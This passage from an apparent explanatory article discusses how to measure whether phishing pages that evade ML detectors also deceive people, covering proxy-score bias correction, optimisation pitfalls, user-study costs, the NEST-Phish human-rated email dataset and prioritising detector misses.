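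Suppose the stand-in predicts that people would accept 40% of 1,000 evading pages. For 60 of these pages, chosen at random, it predicts 42%, but people accept 50%. Adding the 8-point difference to the original 40% gives a corrected estimate of 48%. This method is right on average even if the stand-in is poor, but better predictions reduce the number of pages people must rate. If predictions and human results have a correlation of ρ, the best version of the method needs about 1 − ρ² times as many rated pages as a study using human ratings alone, which is 36% as many at a correlation of 0.8 and 91% at 0.3.

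### What happens when attackers optimise against it

A stand-in for users that passes these checks can still fail when someone uses it to search for better attacks. Its predictions contain some error, so an attacker who generates many pages and keeps the highest-scoring one favours pages that the stand-in overrates as well as pages that deceive users.

Suppose pages deceive 30% of people on average, and the true rates and the stand-in's errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-scoring of 10 pages will have a predicted rate of about 52% and a true rate of about 41%. For the best-scoring of 1,000, the rates will be about 76% and 53%. The larger search finds a better page, but the overestimate roughly doubles, from 11 points to 23.

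A directed search can do more damage than this, because it can look for changes that affect only the score. *VisualPhishNet* tested its own similarity measure in this way. Adding noise too faint for people to see lowered the share of phishing pages matched to the right brand by about 10%. Retraining on such pages reduced the drop to 2.5%. The retrained model would still need testing against an attacker who had adapted to it.

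Researchers have the same problem when they optimise an attack against a similarity score and then report that score as evidence that people won't notice the attack. They need new human judgements of the optimised samples, because a score that matches human judgements on ordinary samples may not match them on samples the search selected.

### Must every attack paper include a user study?

Yuan and colleagues want attacks tested on both machines and people, but they concede that it is hard to run a user study on top of making a substantial technical contribution.

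Getting ethics approval, designing the questions, reading thousands of written answers and knowing how to analyse them are usually bigger obstacles to a user study than paying the participants. One study paid its 470 participants $2.20 each, or $1,034 in total, and the 61 participants in *PhishGen* received £2 each. A team of machine-learning specialists may design or analyse a user study badly, and a poor study can mislead readers more than none at all.

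Whether a paper needs a user study should depend on what it claims. A paper that claims only to have found a weakness in a classifier does not need one. Automated tests are also better for diagnosis, because researchers can change one feature at a time, repeat the test thousands of times and check whether a repair worked. Even an attack that would fool no one can help researchers find a fault. If typos get a page past a detector, the detector relies too heavily on exact wording, and an attacker might exploit that by rewording the page in ways readers wouldn't notice.

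A paper that claims an attack threatens users needs evidence about users. If the attack changes only hidden code, screenshots confirming that the page looks the same before and after can be enough. But if the change is visible and the paper has no results from human participants, it should draw conclusions only about the classifier.

### Datasets that other researchers can reuse

Shared human ratings would spare many teams from running their own baseline study. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* provides 146 emails set in a fictitious energy company, 69 of them phishing. Thirty people, paid $360 in total, judged every email, and the researchers released each person's answers. Participants accepted 25.3% of the phishing emails as legitimate.

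The researchers also trained classifiers on the emails. The best one caught 95.7% of the phishing emails, or about 66 of the 69. If the emails it missed were no harder or easier for people than the rest, about 1.1% of the phishing would get past both the classifier and the reader. But emails with few warning signs may be hard for both. If the three missed emails each deceived 60% of readers, this share would be 2.6%. Because the dataset includes human results for each email, anyone who tests a new classifier on it can calculate the share directly.

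These ratings apply only to the emails as people saw them, so an altered email needs new ratings, with the original rating serving as a baseline. The participants had just completed training on how to spot phishing, so the 25.3% is probably lower than it would be among unprepared employees. Once the ratings are public, language models may be trained on them and could then seem to predict human judgements they have memorised. Keeping some ratings private would help prevent this.

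### Which misses to fix first

A company that sorts its detector's misses only by cause will fix the most common fault first, even if another fault lets through attacks that deceive more people.

Suppose a detector misses 900 crude phishing pages and 100 good imitations, and each page gets 20 visits. If visitors trusted them at the rates in the *VisualPhishNet* study, the crude pages would deceive about 540 people and the good imitations about 1,300, so a tenth of the missed pages would account for about 70% of the people deceived. Catching half of the crude pages would improve the detection rate far more than catching half of the good imitations, but would protect fewer than half as many people.

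The ratings have to be detailed enough for this. In the Nebulon emails, people caught only 42% of the phishing about physical access to buildings but 88% of the phishing about surveys and prizes. Those figures come from two emails and four emails respectively, and the overall differences between topics were not statistically significant, so they are weak grounds for giving building access priority. Ranking individual emails, or groups that share a known flaw, is safer than ranking topics.

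The company also has to consider how easily attackers could improve a page. A crude page that gets through because the detector can't parse its layout deceives few people. But if the same fault would let a polished page through, the phisher only has to copy the real site more carefully to deceive more people, so a low deception rate now is a poor reason to leave the fault unfixed.
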